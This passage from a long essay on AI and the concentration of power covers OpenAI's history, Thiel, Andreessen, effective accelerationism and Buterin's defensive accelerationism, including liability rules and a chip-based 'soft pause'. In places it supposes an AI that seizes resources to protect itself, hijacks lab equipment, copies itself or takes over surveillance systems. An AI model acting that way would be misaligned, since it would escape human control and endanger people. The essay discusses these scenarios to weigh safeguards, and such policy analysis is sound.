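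The founders discussed a for-profit company to pay for this, and Musk asked for majority ownership, initial control and the job of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might create "an AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk create one instead. They also told Altman they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk ended the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

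OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing the company, so it had reason to choose emails that made him look bad. But in one of them Musk says his control "will change quickly" and that he expects to end up with about a quarter of the votes on a larger board. His colleagues doubted that he would give up control once the company was close to AGI, and decentralists have the same doubt about anyone who promises to hold power temporarily.

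In January 2018 the founders considered selling a digital coin to raise money. Some of the safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. The founders had dropped the idea by March. Also in January, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, made a more basic criticism. He wrote that a laboratory that publishes its research but cannot afford to compete may "be making things worse", because Google can copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. Musk left the board in February. A year later OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in.

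### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had published a replica of the full model in August, so withholding the original delayed public access to such a model by six months at most.

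GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI did not publish its weights. Instead, customers sent text to the company's computers and received the model's answer. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for its research, that few people could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who abused the service. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, citing competition and safety.

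OpenAI partly reversed course in 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a strong reasoning model, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, the smaller of which could run on a good laptop. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights. When it signed the open-weights letter of July 2026, it was still publishing some models and selling access to its best.

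### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI's response, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", as proof that Musk had never expected OpenAI to open-source AGI. Musk withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court.

By the time the case came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, it was mostly about money and the duties of a charity. Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to Altman and Brockman "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). He asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and to award a charitable trust damages of $150 billion, according to Fortune (2026), or $134 billion, according to other reports. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, an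 advisory jury of nine found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026), so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which was apparently still pending in late 2026.

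### Was the argument wrong?

OpenAI's history is not evidence against Altman's claim that many holders of AI would keep a bad holder in check, because OpenAI never put powerful AI in many people's hands. From 2019 until 2025, the strongest language model it had released openly was GPT-2, which was too weak to give anyone much power. Alexander's worst case is also untested, since AI has so far improved over years and several companies have kept pace with each other.

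The assumption that publishing research would distribute power proved wrong. Karpathy's criticism holds even if everyone involved was sincere, because when progress depends on enormous computing clusters, free research is most useful to whoever owns them. A decentralist can accept this and still want to spread AI by other means, such as publishing model weights or sharing computing power.

Commercial incentives explain much of OpenAI's retreat from openness, though not its beginning. Before OpenAI had a product or knew that it needed billions of dollars, Sutskever already wanted it to become less open. But the company closed its models further as they became more valuable, and it released open weights again after a competitor had won attention with them. Its motive is hard to infer from this record because concern for safety and pursuit of profit would mostly have led to the same decisions.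 Either a purely cautious laboratory or a purely commercial one that needed to recruit might have published freely at first and then stopped.

Musk concluded that the world needed another laboratory. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said he did not want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI", according to Fortune (2023). He had helped found OpenAI for the same reason. Another competitor makes any one company easier to keep in check if Altman was right in 2015, but it also gives every company less time to test what it builds if OpenAI's early critics were right.

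## Andreessen, Thiel and effective accelerationism

The investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, both original backers of OpenAI, debated technology and politics at Stanford University on 31 January 2018. "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist," Thiel said, according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). CTOvision quotes a longer version, in which he first says that crypto decentralizes and AI centralizes. Over the next few years, investors and pseudonymous social-media accounts brought the case for decentralization to a much larger audience than the cypherpunks had reached, though not all of them shared Thiel's view of AI.

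### Thiel's two warnings

Thiel had co-founded the payment company PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. By "communist" he meant that AI favours whoever can collect the most information. In 2019 he associated AI with centralized databases and surveillance, and compared it to the all-seeing eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings* (Boing Boing, 2019). Mind Matters (2021) quoted him as saying that the computer knows more about you than you do, and that Communist China loves AI and dislikes crypto. He was still making the comparison in August 2024 on Joe Rogan's podcast, which Benzinga covered in *Peter Thiel's Tech Prophecy*.

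Hayek thought that no planner could gather what millions of people know, but Thiel suspected that AI might make this possible. His slogan suited the AI of 2018, when face recognition and targeted advertising depended on huge stores of personal data. It fits language models less well, since people can run small open-weight ones at home. Crypto also does not always protect people from surveillance, since Bitcoin's ledger is public and police have used it to trace payments.

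Thiel, who had called himself "still mostly a libertarian" on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, argued in speeches and interviews from about 2023 that fear of nuclear war, engineered plagues or runaway AI could lead people to accept a world government. He reasoned that a ban on a dangerous technology works only if every country obeys it, and that it could be enforced only by a body with power over every country, which nobody could then escape or overthrow. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he put this in Christian terms, saying that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon.

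One of his examples was Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom imagined a discovery that let anyone make a nuclear bomb from simple materials, and argued that civilisation would probably need extremely effective policing and global governance to survive it. He did not say that the world was already in this position, and he acknowledged that a tyrant could abuse these powers.

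Thiel accepts that technology could cause a catastrophe, so his argument is about the harm that preventing one could do. Its weakest step is the claim that only a world government could prevent one. Nuclear inspectors work under a treaty that countries can leave, which lets some weapons spread. North Korea left in 2003 and then built a bomb. Whether a similar arrangement would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm one defector could do. Douthat pointed out that an aspiring world ruler might like Palantir's products. Thiel answered that he did not think he was helping such a ruler come to power.

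### Baptists and bootleggers

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of academics and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A week later Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the first popular web browser and later co-founded the investment firm a16z, published a 7,000-word essay in reply to the general alarm about AI. He told a podcast that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in Fortune.

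Andreessen (2023) takes the main political argument of *Why AI Will Save the World* from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on principle, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor that day without competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. A likely reason is that the companies follow a law's details more closely than voters, who focus on its purpose.

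His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. JPMorgan Chase, the largest, did grow in dollar terms, from about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to $3.9 trillion at the end of 2023. But the American economy grew slightly faster over the same period, so these figures do not show that the law helped the bank outgrow the rest of the economy.

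A company might support an AI rule it would profit from because it honestly fears AI, so its support alone does not show that regulation works this way. Lobbying records would be better evidence, especially if they showed large companies opposing exemptions for small rivals or trying to remove only the parts that would restrain themselves. The cost of compliance matters too. A $5 million audit takes 0.05 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. After the rule takes effect, researchers could check whether fewer new companies enter the market than in similar countries without it.

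The evidence from 2023 was mixed. In May Sam Altman told the US Senate that he favoured licences for the most capable models, which is what a bootlegger would want, though he also wanted to spare smaller companies. In June *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, which fits the theory less well.

Andreessen concedes that questioning people's motives does not answer their arguments, then turns to those arguments. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is not alive and has no more goals than a toaster. But a chess program is not alive either, and it can beat a person who is trying hard to stop it. Safety researchers worry about that kind of competence directed at the wrong goal. Andreessen's better objection is to ask what evidence would prove these researchers wrong, and how anyone would know the danger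 was getting close. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on the text, complains that Andreessen changes his account of AI to suit the argument. Andreessen first promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, then a few pages later describes AI as only code.

In the full essay, on a16z's website, Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, but replies that their acts are already illegal and that defenders can use AI too. He argues that because AI is only "math and code", stopping its spread might take a world government that monitors every computer. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would give whoever sets its rules enormous power to censor. His greatest fear is that China will win the AI race and export the technology as a tool of control. He wants large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all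 to build AI as fast as they can, with no government protection for the large companies.

### The manifesto

Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) expanded his defence of AI into a general creed. He cites Hayek for the view that "centralization will starve you to death", and claims that markets prevent monopolies. His list of enemies includes cartels and regulatory capture, but also "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". In June he had at least discussed the case for caution about AI, but he now wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented "is a form of murder".

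The same reasoning can justify a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, each year of delay would result in six million preventable deaths. But eight billion people are alive now, so a year's delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Andreessen avoids this comparison only because he thinks AI poses no such risk.

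He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces. Nordhaus studied American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when most inventors had to worry about imitators. His figure also measures money rather than the power that concerns decentralists. A company could charge very little for an AI system that everyone needed and still be able to switch it off.

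Buterin (2023) replied the following month in *My techno-optimism*. He shares Andreessen's hopes for technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. He argues that some technologies make the world better more reliably than others, and that some can limit the damage others do. He does not expect the pursuit of profit to lead automatically to the right ones.

### The physics of e/acc

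The manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with an account called Beff Jezos. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the person behind it as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, set out the principles of effective accelerationism in July 2022. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

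Living things take in useful energy, such as sunlight or food, and give off heat. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it, which he calls "dissipative adaptation". Jezos and bayeslord infer from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. They regard evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this process, and want people to help it along. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* puts this supposed principle at the core of e/acc.

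The mathematics supports a narrower claim. If a system gives off heat *Q* to surroundings at temperature *T*, the path it took is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as the exact reverse of that path, where *k* is a constant of nature. This is why smoke and ash do not turn back into a log. The formula only compares a process with its own reverse, not two different futures, such as a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy and one that destroys itself.

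Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast things happen. At ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamonds don't noticeably turn into graphite. A movement that wants to go faster therefore needs another reason to think faster is better.

Even perfect physics would not establish what people should do. The *Notes* ask people to follow the "will of the universe", and so move from what tends to happen to what ought to happen. David Hume warned against this step in the eighteenth century. A reader, commenting under the essay, imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that is no reason to let her die.

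Verdon could restate the argument as practical advice. If societies that capture more energy outcompete the others, people who want their own society to last should help it grow. This avoids Hume's objection by relying on something people already want. However, many of them also want human beings to survive, and the *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future in which machines replaced humanity could count as a success. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that these machines would be "zombies" without consciousness, because conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage. This is a guess about what consciousness is for, and if it is wrong, the machines that replaced humanity might not be conscious. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* picked out the claim as a central point of disagreement.

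Andreessen's version is friendlier to people. He insists that "all the machines work for us".

### Speed and dispersal

The *Notes* also argue against central control without relying on thermodynamics. Regulators work with simple models of a complicated world, and information is often distorted by the time it reaches the top of a hierarchy. If someone corrupts the people at the top, everyone below them suffers. In the *Notes*' version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. By analogy, an economy improves faster when companies try very different things, and a rule that makes them all alike slows that improvement.

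But competition also reduces variety. If two equal firms grow by 10 and 30 per cent a year, after twenty years the faster one will be 28 times as large as the other and have about 97 per cent of their combined business. New competitors can restore the variety only if they can afford to enter. Buterin raised a similar objection in 2023, according to Unchained. Many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, and he feared that leaving AI to the free market would produce one.

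People can oppose central control without wanting speed. A government crash programme to build advanced AI would be fast and highly centralized. A treaty that limited the size of training runs but left dozens of companies in business would slow development and might leave power more dispersed. In a fast race, computing costs can force out all but the richest companies, and the same lead brings a bigger advantage. Governments that fear losing may merge the remaining projects or take them over.

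Buterin also worries about races between countries. According to Unchained, he dislikes the enthusiasm for military technology among effective accelerationists. He thinks they assume that the strongest power will reliably be one of the good guys. Andreessen makes the same assumption when he wants the United States to win.

### Verdon against Buterin, April 2026

Verdon, who now runs the AI hardware company Extropic, discussed these questions with Buterin on a podcast hosted by Eddy Lazzarin of a16z's cryptocurrency arm and Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs. The episode first appeared as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, and a16z rereleased it on 9 April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

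According to MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, Verdon argued that broad acceleration is the best remedy for monopoly, while Buterin wanted decentralized infrastructure built for defence. Acceleration could wear down a leader's advantage if new methods reach small companies and individuals within months, but it will increase that advantage if the leader keeps the methods secret and uses them to find the next ones.

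Buterin described two dangers. One was that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would fall into the wrong hands. The other, which he said keeps him awake at night, was that AI surveillance would make authoritarian control permanent, as Coinlive reported. Verdon's theory is somewhat reassuring because it predicts that a society under rigid control will eventually fall behind a freer one, but a global dictatorship would have no freer society to compete with.

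They also discussed whether to slow AI down. Buterin said that AGI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. According to Coinlive, he considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. The earlier calculation shows how these opinions can be consistent. If each year of delay results in six million deaths, a four-year delay results in 24 million, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. A 400-year delay would result in 2.4 billion deaths and would have to lower the risk by 30 points. However, Buterin was not sure that humanity could choose the eight-year path.

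He also complained that progress is uneven, using the phrase "extremely imbalanced acceleration" for an American city where some people build advanced technology while others sleep on the street. Verdon's founding text measures progress by how much energy a civilisation captures and uses, which would be the same however people shared the benefits.

Lazzarin also appeared in an a16z episode called *The Case Against an AI Pause*. Two of the firm's partners, Martin Casado and Anjney Midha, have made similar arguments for rapid development. They say that policymakers wrongly compared open-source AI with nuclear weapons and overlooked "marginal risk", according to the episode summary on Podfriend. Marginal risk is the harm that people could do with a new model beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. Stopping a model that adds little marginal risk would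 therefore prevent little harm. The partners also credit China's rapid progress with helping to shift the American debate from pausing AI to winning the race.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but developers have to estimate it again for every model, and the result depends on the starting point. If each release makes serious misuse 10 per cent more likely than the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but ten releases make misuse about 2.6 times as likely. The argument about China is strong against a pause by one country but much weaker against the worldwide pause that Scott Alexander prefers.

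### Who profits from which answer

People who worry about AI safety reply to Andreessen that a warning can be true whatever the motives of the person giving it. Andreessen grants this in principle, but in the same essay he says that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard he is one too, since his firm, a16z, invests in AI companies and would lose money if regulation held them back. The firm has since lobbied against a Californian safety bill and spent heavily on elections. In the legal notice on its website, a16z says it is "acting in its own financial interest" in its cryptocurrency investments. Verdon sells hardware for AI, and Buterin's fortune is largely in the currency of the network he co-founded.

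These interests are a good reason to check what each of them says, especially about matters that outsiders cannot observe, such as what a company's unreleased models can do. But they do not explain everyone's views. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky was warning about misalignment in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone would pay for such work. May and Hughes expressed their fear of centralized power in manifestos they wrote years before anyone could invest in a cryptocurrency.

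## Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within a week. Ten days after the dismissal, Buterin published "My techno-optimism" and used the affair as a warning. OpenAI had given a non-profit board power over the company so that it could be stopped from taking dangerous risks. In Buterin's view, the result was that five people made a momentous decision based on secret information, refused to explain it, and drove the staff to side with a billionaire. He complained that far too many plans for saving the world involve giving a small group enormous power and hoping they use it well.

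Buterin thinks the board might have reason to worry. In his view, later technology usually fixes the problems that earlier technology caused, but only when people make an effort, as governments did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. AI could be different because it might leave no one alive to fix anything. Gathering resources and protecting itself would help a superintelligent AI achieve almost any goal, and people could get in the way because they use resources and could threaten it. Buterin calls this speculative, but cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average.

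Buterin's other fear, which he raised again with Verdon in 2026, is a permanent dictatorship. In the past, even a despot could watch only so many people, and opponents could regroup in distant places, as in the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let 500 people, or five, control a whole country.

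Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is Buterin's attempt to deal with both dangers. It builds on "differential technological development", an idea Nick Bostrom published in 2002, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Buterin adds that the protection should not depend on a central authority.

### Why defence matters for freedom

Fewer people die in a world where defence is easy, but Buterin is more interested in the political benefit. People who can hold off an army don't have to accept a ruler's terms in return for protection. He expects a world that favours attackers to go through a period of war of all against all and end up under the rule of the strongest.

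Buterin's main example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive while its cantons kept much of the power. He also mentions Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, whose peoples long lived outside state control. The open Eurasian steppes, by contrast, were easy to invade and harshly governed.

These cases illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it, since Buterin picked them. Mountainous Afghanistan has had little peace or freedom, while flat Denmark is very democratic. Castles also made defence easier, but they gave the lords who owned them power over everyone nearby. Buterin accepts the point about castles, and it is a good reason for d/acc's supporters to consider who controls a defence as well as how well it works.

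Another of Buterin's reasons for preferring defence comes from a crowdfunding experiment on Ethereum. Some donors disliked the projects that were receiving the most money, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated this. He concluded that groups without a leader are fairly good at rewarding people but bad at deciding whom to punish. Defence reduces the number of decisions about punishment. If vaccines arrive quickly, for instance, a government has less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

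It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, points out that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) also considers a simple test that classifies a technology as offensive if one group can use it to kill another. But a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, and that would not make vaccines offensive. Buterin grants that some cases are unclear but thinks the distinction is still useful, much as the concept of freedom is.

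### Four kinds of defence

Physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains, so he wants tools that help communities live without imports. He also praises Starlink, the satellite network that kept Ukraine online during the Russian invasion. Starlink is an odd example for a decentralist, because one company owns it and decides where it works.

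Buterin's examples of biological defence include air filters and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills airborne germs. Filters work without identifying the virus, so they also protect against new diseases. He would add early detection and open-source vaccines that people could make locally, all within a month of an outbreak.

One of Buterin's favourite tools for cyber defence is the zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A voter could use her digital passport to prove that she is a citizen who has not yet voted, without revealing which citizen she is. The vote's organisers could then exclude bots and repeat voters without keeping a list of who voted for what.

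Information defence covers cases where reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is. Everyone can agree that breaking into someone's wallet is wrong, but people argue over what counts as misinformation. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a correction only when users who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. X still owns the system, but no editor decides which corrections are published.

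Buterin admits that none of this would by itself keep people in charge of a superintelligent AI. Even a friendly one might leave human beings as pets. He hopes people will eventually merge with AI. Developers would first build tools that respond to people at every step instead of agents that work alone, and later connect brains and computers directly. He concedes that the later stages "get weird". Nielsen is more pessimistic and expects people who depend on such technology to end up under the control of those who build it, even if the code is open.

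### A monopoly or a ten-year delay

In November 2023 Buterin asked his followers to imagine a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, and to choose between letting one body have it ten years before anyone else and delaying it ten years for everybody. On each of three platforms, he ran separate polls with a company, a government and a multinational body as the possible monopolist. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin said the strength of this preference surprised him.

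Each poll was small, and Buterin's followers are not a representative sample. Nielsen notes that people interested in alternatives to state-run money are likely to oppose central control of anything else. Running the poll nine times does not correct this bias if similar people answered each time. The question also ruled out free release, so the results do not show how many respondents would have preferred it to either option.

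Buterin nevertheless thought the result was a warning for anyone designing AI regulation. Licences restrict AI to fewer people, which is the outcome his respondents liked least. He wondered whether a ban on the most advanced AI, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, would be more popular if governments also required developers to publish every model they were still allowed to build. But he says in the same essay that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm.

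He also doubts the usual decentralist alternative, in which many companies build many AIs that keep each other in check. Ethereum itself needed years of effort to avoid depending on one program. Prysm once ran more than 70 per cent of the network's validators, the computers that approve transactions, and its share fell below 45 per cent because people deliberately switched. Such a campaign could not work once AIs were more powerful than the people trying to restrain them.

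How long a balance between AIs lasts depends on how they grow. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between any two stays the same. If the growth rate itself rises, the leader pulls away. Suppose the leader's ability after *t* months is 1/(10 − *t*), and its rival, always one month behind, has 1/(11 − *t*). The leader starts out 1.1 times as capable as its rival. After nine months it is twice as capable, and less than a month later, when *t* is 9.9, it is eleven times as capable.

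### What fails when a part is missing

A year after coining the term, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained why he wants decentralization, defence and acceleration together.

Buterin argues that decentralization without a preference for defence is just e/acc with more participants. It may prevent one particular group from becoming dictators, but if attacking stays easier than defending, the world remains at constant risk of a catastrophe. Somebody may eventually offer to protect everyone and never give up the role. He applies this criticism to many supporters of "decentralized AI", and also thinks they have no good answer to AIs disempowering humanity as a whole.

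Buterin argues that without decentralization, the authority in charge of safety can become the danger. He gives two examples from Covid-19: governments had funded risky virus research that may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. The origin of the virus is still disputed. The WHO's slowness is a stronger example, because one central body's wrong decision affected advice in many countries.

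Buterin argues that slowing technological progress deprives people of the benefits of growth and gives an advantage to whoever cheats. He accepts that restraint has sometimes worked, as with the treaties that have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but he does not expect it to work forever.

Buterin's combination of positions has remained fairly stable. In a May 2026 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he described "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away people's freedom to act. In his November 2026 essay against Scott Alexander, he again called for open models and distributed defences, along with international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

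### Liability

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They said d/acc would be a fine plan if strong AI were fifty years away. But if human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three, they argued, there is no time to refit the world's buildings and computers, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down.

His first answer is to let people sue for the harm AI does. He prefers this to detailed rules, which he thinks go out of date quickly, and he found the same fault in the Californian bill SB 1047. Ideally, he thinks, users would bear most of the liability, because they decide what the AI does. They would then want tools that follow instructions closely, and would avoid systems that might act outside those instructions.

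Because some users are poor or anonymous, Buterin would also hold companies liable if they develop AI or offer it as a service. He suggests that the law treat responsibility as a tax on control. A company that keeps control of its model would have to use some of that control for public purposes, while a developer who gives control away would have fewer obligations. This favours open-weight models, a risk he considers acceptable because he thinks the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway.

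Buterin's most unusual idea is to hold people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment. If a rogue AI took over a laboratory's DNA synthesis machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would have to pay. Every owner of a dangerous machine would then have a reason to secure it against any attacker. A possible drawback for decentralists is that small owners might find security too expensive and rent equipment from the largest companies instead.

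The threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters because a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected cost is only about $1 million a year. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover a disaster that ended civilisation. Buterin notes that liability also does little to restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

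### The soft pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure module that checks each week for a digital signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. If any signature was missing, the chip would stop. Consumer devices would be exempt. He expects the weekly check to be annoying enough that people would resist extending it to laptops.

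Training a model takes a roughly fixed amount of computation. If a run normally lasts three months and the cut removes a fraction *c* of computing power, the run will last 3/(1 − *c*) months. A 90 per cent cut stretches it to 30 months, and a 99 per cent cut to 300 months, or 25 years. In a two-year pause, the developer would complete the equivalent of 2.4 months of normal work under a 90 per cent cut and about a week under a 99 per cent cut.

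These figures rest on two unsafe assumptions, that methods stay the same and that the developer keeps the same share of the world's computing power. If the computation needed halves every year and the developer can use each improvement immediately, the 30 months shrink to about 17, less than the two-year pause, and the 25 years shrink to just over four. A project that used a tenth of the world's chips before a 90 per cent cut could keep its full speed if a government gave it all the remaining chips.

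The cut in available chips would also limit models that already exist. With a hundredth of the chips, a runaway AI could run only about a hundredth as many copies of itself. Buterin thinks this could decide whether people win a fast-moving struggle against it.

Installing the modules would also take time. If industrial computing power doubles every year and every new chip has a module from now on, older chips will still provide more than a tenth of the total for over three years, and more than a hundredth for over six and a half. Unless owners replaced or switched off their old chips, the pause would not be ready for the very short timelines that led Buterin to propose it.

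A switch that can stop most of the world's AI resembles the central control that decentralists oppose, but official bodies could not use Buterin's switch selectively. The weekly signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies could not shut down a critic or a rival country and leave their friends running. The Clipper chip of 1993 also built an official power into other people's hardware, but officials with its keys could have listened to one chosen person. Buterin contrasts his scheme with American export controls, which restrict other countries on the assumption that one's own can be trusted. He also thinks the scheme would make military exemptions harder than an ordinary law would, because inspectors could check chips at random.

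This answers the worry about favouritism better than the worry about blackmail. Any of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, and whoever captured one could demand something in return for signing. If each body independently had a 5 per cent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, there would be about a 14 per cent chance of at least one wrongful stop each year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would lower that to less than 1 per cent, but two bodies would then have to agree to start a pause in a real emergency. A government that secretly made chips without the module would also gain a great deal during a pause.

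Buterin compared his scheme with a simpler one in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of AI data centres. Buterin gave arguments on both sides, although the headline of Basu's article, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, makes his reply sound hostile. His post, as copied in *Vitalik* (energys@Brenda, 2026), begins with the argument for a moratorium: "slowdown gud". He also welcomed a discussion about treating giant clusters differently from consumer hardware. But he thought that companies could easily get around the proposed halt and that a "pause button" for a more critical moment would be more useful.

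A moratorium on new data centres would leave existing ones running. If computing power would otherwise double in a year, stopping all construction for that year would leave the world with half the computing power it would have had, compared with a tenth or less under the soft pause. But a moratorium needs no new chips or international bodies. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented a moratorium bill as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill would stop new data centres in the United States until national safeguards exist (Daly 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

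Buterin regards liability and the soft pause as temporary measures that allow time to build defences, because he expects that laptops will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Whether adequate defences are possible remains an open question.

### If the world is vulnerable

In his vulnerable world hypothesis, which Peter Thiel uses as a warning about world government, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no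 body can make all countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a destructive technology.

To show what preventing catastrophe might require, Nick Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to interpret. Buterin cites this as the extreme form of safety without decentralization.

Nielsen calls black balls of this sort "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that could end civilisation and are easy to make once somebody knows how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such technologies exist. If some do, he thinks it is a good start but lacks the only workable protection, which is never discovering them. Nobody can be sure in advance what an experiment will uncover. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) cites a 1954 American hydrogen-bomb test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15.

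Buterin replied in 2025 that defenders should "armor the sheep" more and hunt wolves less, making the world less vulnerable to begin with. He argued that universal surveillance needs a single ruler of the world, which doesn't exist, and that countries trying to become one would frighten each other into an arms race. He added that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

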